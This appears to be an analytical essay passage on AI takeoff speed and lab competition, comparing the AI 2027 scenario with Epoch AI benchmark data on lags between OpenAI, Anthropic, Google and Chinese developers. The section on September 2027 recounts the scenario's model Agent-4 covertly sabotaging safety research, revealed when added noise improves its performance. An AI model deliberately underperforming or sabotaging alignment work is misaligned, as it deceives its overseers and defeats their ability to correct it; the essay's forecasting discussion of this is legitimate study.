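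This doesn't mean that AI made OpenAI's research seven times as fast. A post in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model it released around March 2026 in much the same way. If this is right, the steep part of the curve mostly shows OpenAI catching up, and people did much of the work behind it. The curve should then flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep it steep or steepen it.

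Pretraining loss also misses a lot of progress because it doesn't include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The slow fall in loss before 2026 therefore understates how much OpenAI's models had improved.

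Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki acknowledged publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve.

Neither curve measures the feedback itself. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer data on how fast each developer's algorithms improve, how it divides its research budget between people and computing power, and what share of its technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest a randomised trial in which some researchers get a more capable model than others and the company compares how much they achieve. A developer could run this trial with models it already has, but its rivals would learn from the results how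 much they could gain by automating their own research.

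## The AI 2027 race scenario and the gaps since measured

AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines a model of automated research with a race between developers. Its takeoff speed comes from a forecast of how fast one company could progress by automating its own research, and that company doesn't slow down because it has close rivals.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated in *Takeoff Forecast* that going from AI that outperforms the best human programmers to superintelligence would take about a year, with wide error margins. Their calculation includes only the leading project. Competition affects the scenario through its characters' choices, many of which depend on how far ahead the leader is.

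### How the lead shapes the story

The leader in the race is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project imagined other American developers 3 to 9 months behind it, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, about six months behind in mid-2026. OpenBrain wants to beat both, so it trains its models above all to help with AI research. By early 2026, with the models' help, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI.

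In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain releases a better model when rivals' public models catch up with its own. By January 2027, it does not need to release its newest model, Agent-2. The company prefers to use Agent-2 internally because the model triples the pace of its algorithmic research.

In July the other American companies release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. They are still about six months behind, as they were at the start, but the gap in capability has grown enormously because by June OpenBrain's AI was already making its research ten times as fast. The companies ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side.

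To catch up, China merges its AI companies into a single project led by DeepCent and plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Its spies expect to succeed only once before OpenBrain improves its security, so China has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. It steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind.

AI 2027 predicted that this gap would grow again. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI makes its research 25 times as fast, compared with 10 times for DeepCent. OpenBrain also has 20% of the world's AI computing power, compared with DeepCent's 10%, and new export restrictions make it harder for China to get chips. The United States has also caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain.

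"Two months behind" can mean that OpenBrain was at DeepCent's present level two months ago, or that DeepCent will need two months to reach OpenBrain's present level. The two measures agree only when the follower moves as fast as the leader did. Suppose the first meaning is intended. At 25 times the normal pace, OpenBrain has done 50 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research in those two months. DeepCent, at 10 times the normal pace, would need five months to do the same.

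### A decision that depends on two months

In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. For example, it does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to go back to the previous model.

In AI 2027, the managers who want to continue argue that the evidence isn't conclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A pause would end the United States' lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

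AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain continues at almost full speed and has superintelligence by December 2027. In the other, a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which could make research 70 times as fast, with a more transparent model that can barely make it 20 times as fast, and its lead over DeepCent starts to shrink.

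In November, the government effectively shuts down the projects of five other American companies to protect what remains of the lead. It sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total to 50%. DeepCent still catches up by December, so OpenBrain has lost its whole lead through about two months of caution. With five times as many chips as DeepCent, OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again. By February 2028 its AI makes research 200 times as fast, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's. DeepCent suspects that its own model is untrustworthy too, but can't slow down without falling further behind. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, one firm can stop because its rival has stopped.

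In AI 2027, slowing down has little effect on the speed of takeoff. In the racing ending, OpenBrain has AI by November 2027 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected to make research about 250 times as fast. In the slower ending, it reaches a speedup of 200 times in February 2028. The gap is only about three months, partly because OpenBrain has taken over its American rivals' chips. Competition in the scenario therefore matters much more to whether people keep control of the AI than to how soon it becomes superhuman. But the scenario's writers chose these dates, so the dates are evidence only of what the writers found plausible.

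### How the predictions turned out

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each of the 15 separately gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, which therefore gets nearly half the weight.

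They also found that the race was closer than they had predicted, with a lead of 0 to 2 months among the top American companies instead of 3 to 9. One reader replied that it no longer made sense to say any one company was in the lead, because different companies were ahead in different areas. The reader also pointed out that the authors hadn't said which company they thought was ahead.

In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's. They had dropped some of the older predictions from the calculation, so the new estimate isn't fully comparable with the previous one. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to take over all of the leading company's programming in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario.

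AI 2027's prediction that China would be about six months behind looked roughly right. Benchmark scores suggested a gap of about four months, but the scenario's authors thought the true gap might be larger. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so a four-month gap would mean that China had a comparable model by August, which they doubted.

However, they saw no sign that China had merged its AI companies or made getting more chips a national priority. In the scenario, both had begun by mid-2026. They also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were less secure than OpenBrain was in the scenario by then, which would make theft easier.

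The scenario has been more accurate about the pace of progress than about who is competing. This affects the September 2027 decision about whether to pause, because if other American companies are only weeks behind, a company that pauses will lose its lead to them before DeepCent catches up. The government could merge the American companies, as it does in the slower ending, but it would have to do so before the pause rather than after it.

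### Whether there is a front-runner

One reviewer of AI 2027 objected to its assumption that one company leads and all others are at least three months behind. OpenAI once had a clear lead, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are now close to one another, and they differ in important ways. The reviewer thought competition between them was a big part of the story, and expected followers to keep benefiting from the leader's work, for instance when researchers change jobs or talk at parties.

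One of the scenario's authors replied that their war games, in which people act out the race, treat the companies separately. The author agreed that the race was closer than expected, but thought this was partly because OpenAI had faltered, and that over a few years one company would probably regain a lead of a couple of months.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A lead of a couple of months would therefore be normal, but it is shorter than the scenario assumed. It is also about the size of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent when OpenBrain's managers decide they can't risk a pause.

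### How to measure a lag in months

Epoch AI sets the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. It found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length came out. At that rate, a one-point rise takes about 26 days.

The simplest way to estimate a lag is to divide the difference in scores by this rate. A more direct way is to look up when the frontier was last at the follower's present level, which still works if progress speeds up. Both methods measure past progress, so neither can be used to predict how long the follower will need to catch up.

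The measured lag depends on which model's release date we use. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, slightly higher than that of GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier. But the first model to score higher than Kimi was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so Kimi was only five months behind the frontier. If we allow for uncertainty in the scores and count Kimi as level with GPT-5.2, which led until early February 2026, the lag falls to about two and a half months.

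Epoch AI used the last of these approaches to compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it did better in at least 5% of these samples.

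The estimate of how far open models lag depends on the method. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if an open model had needed a higher score to count as having caught up. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI had earlier compared Chinese and American models, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were 7 months behind on average. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest just before the first Chinese model overtook GPT-4 in May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so comparing Chinese with American models mostly measures the same gap as comparing open with closed ones.

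### The gaps between companies in 2026

The next table shows some of the leading models at the end of May 2026, with scores from Epoch AI. The last column converts each model's difference from the top score into months, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Model | Developer | Score | Uncertainty range | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159 | 156–167 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 157 | 154–165 | 2 |
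| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156 | 153–164 | 3 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 155 | 151–164 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 152 | 148–159 | 7 |

The ranges for the American models overlap so much that their order could easily be wrong. The measured lags also depend on release dates. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score when it came out, two months before GPT-5.5 Pro, so Google's two-month lag may only mean that its next model wasn't out yet. A new release can also change a company's position quickly. Compared with the frontier's long-run trend, OpenAI was nearly six months behind in September 2024 and more than a month ahead in December, when it released the full version of o1.

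By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

Differences this small are within the range of Epoch's revisions. Mantell and Stewart give Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166, while Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 164. At 14 points a year, two points equal nearly two months of progress, as much as the largest lead the AI 2027 authors found in February. Revisions can also change the order of the models. In Epoch's data from the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in the data from May 2026 it was slightly behind.

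A single lag in months also can't describe the gap between two companies that lead in different areas. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 in software engineering. The software score is probably more relevant to a race to automate AI research.

The models released in November show the same problem. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had almost the same score at the top of Epoch's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and had people grade the results. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

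*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a different ranking using 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. We can't convert either result into months because we don't know how quickly scores on these tasks have been rising.

People who use the models see even smaller differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494, OpenAI 1,481 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,424. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

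### Models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons use models that companies have released or allowed others to test. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap between open and closed models, because the leading companies don't always release their best models. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

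The error from unreleased models depends on how long each side waits:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If both companies release their models two months after building them, the measured lag is correct. But if the leader waits seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the follower waits one, then when the measured lag is four months, the real lag is ten months.

DeepSeek's R1 came out only a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1, which it roughly matched. But in a footnote to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project wrote that it thought the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a model as good as R1 for several months before releasing o1.

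These delays seem to have shortened since then. The reader who questioned whether any company was ahead guessed that the public now gets the best programming models about a month after the companies do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 less than two and a half months apart, and the reader doubted that it already had 4.6 when it released 4.5. This was speculation, and Anthropic later held back Mythos Preview.

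In the scenario, the delay in releasing models grows just as research speeds up. By May 2027, OpenBrain's AI is making its algorithms improve at least four times as fast, but the company hasn't released either of its two newest models. Anyone comparing public models at that point would greatly underestimate its lead. So if a company started to pull away as single-project accounts describe, public scores might not show it for months.

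Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could correct for this. They would need to know when each company's staff first used each model, and to run the same tests on every model. They would only have to publish the resulting lags, not how the models work.

### Whether the gaps have widened

Single-project accounts predict that a leader's advantage will grow once its AI does much of the research. Among the top American companies, the leader's advantage has shrunk so far. GPT-4 led for about a year, no later model up to July 2026 led for as long as four months, and in October 2026 two companies shared first place. The length of a lead doesn't exactly measure how far rivals lag, since a company can also end its own model's lead by releasing a better one. But if one company had been pulling away, its models would have stayed in first place.

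The gap between open and closed models may have grown slightly. Epoch AI put it at three months, or 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, in early 2026. This is weak evidence of a change because the uncertainty range for the later gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the earlier figure. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart report that the best open model in October 2026 scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

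Chinese models were seven months behind on average up to 2025, and the best open models were four months behind in 2026. Most of this difference could come from the method rather than from China catching up, since the lag in 2026 was six months under the stricter rule.

By METR's estimate, Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. The old rate was 14 points a year. If two companies were level in April 2026 and one then improved at twice that rate, it would be 7 points ahead by October. The other, still improving at the old rate, would need another six months to reach that level. A gap of this size would be easy to see despite the uncertainty in the scores, but there was none between the public models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

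The most likely explanation is that the other companies have sped up too. They also use AI in their research and can learn from one another's results. This fits Christiano's picture of many projects speeding up together. Anthropic could also have a much better model that it hasn't released, or its progress could be faster mainly on tasks that have little effect on the index.

This is fairly good evidence that no company had a large and growing lead in its public models by October 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen later in takeoff, because faster research had been visible for less than a year and the feedback was probably not yet self-sustaining. A company that ends up far ahead might look only slightly stronger than its rivals a year earlier.
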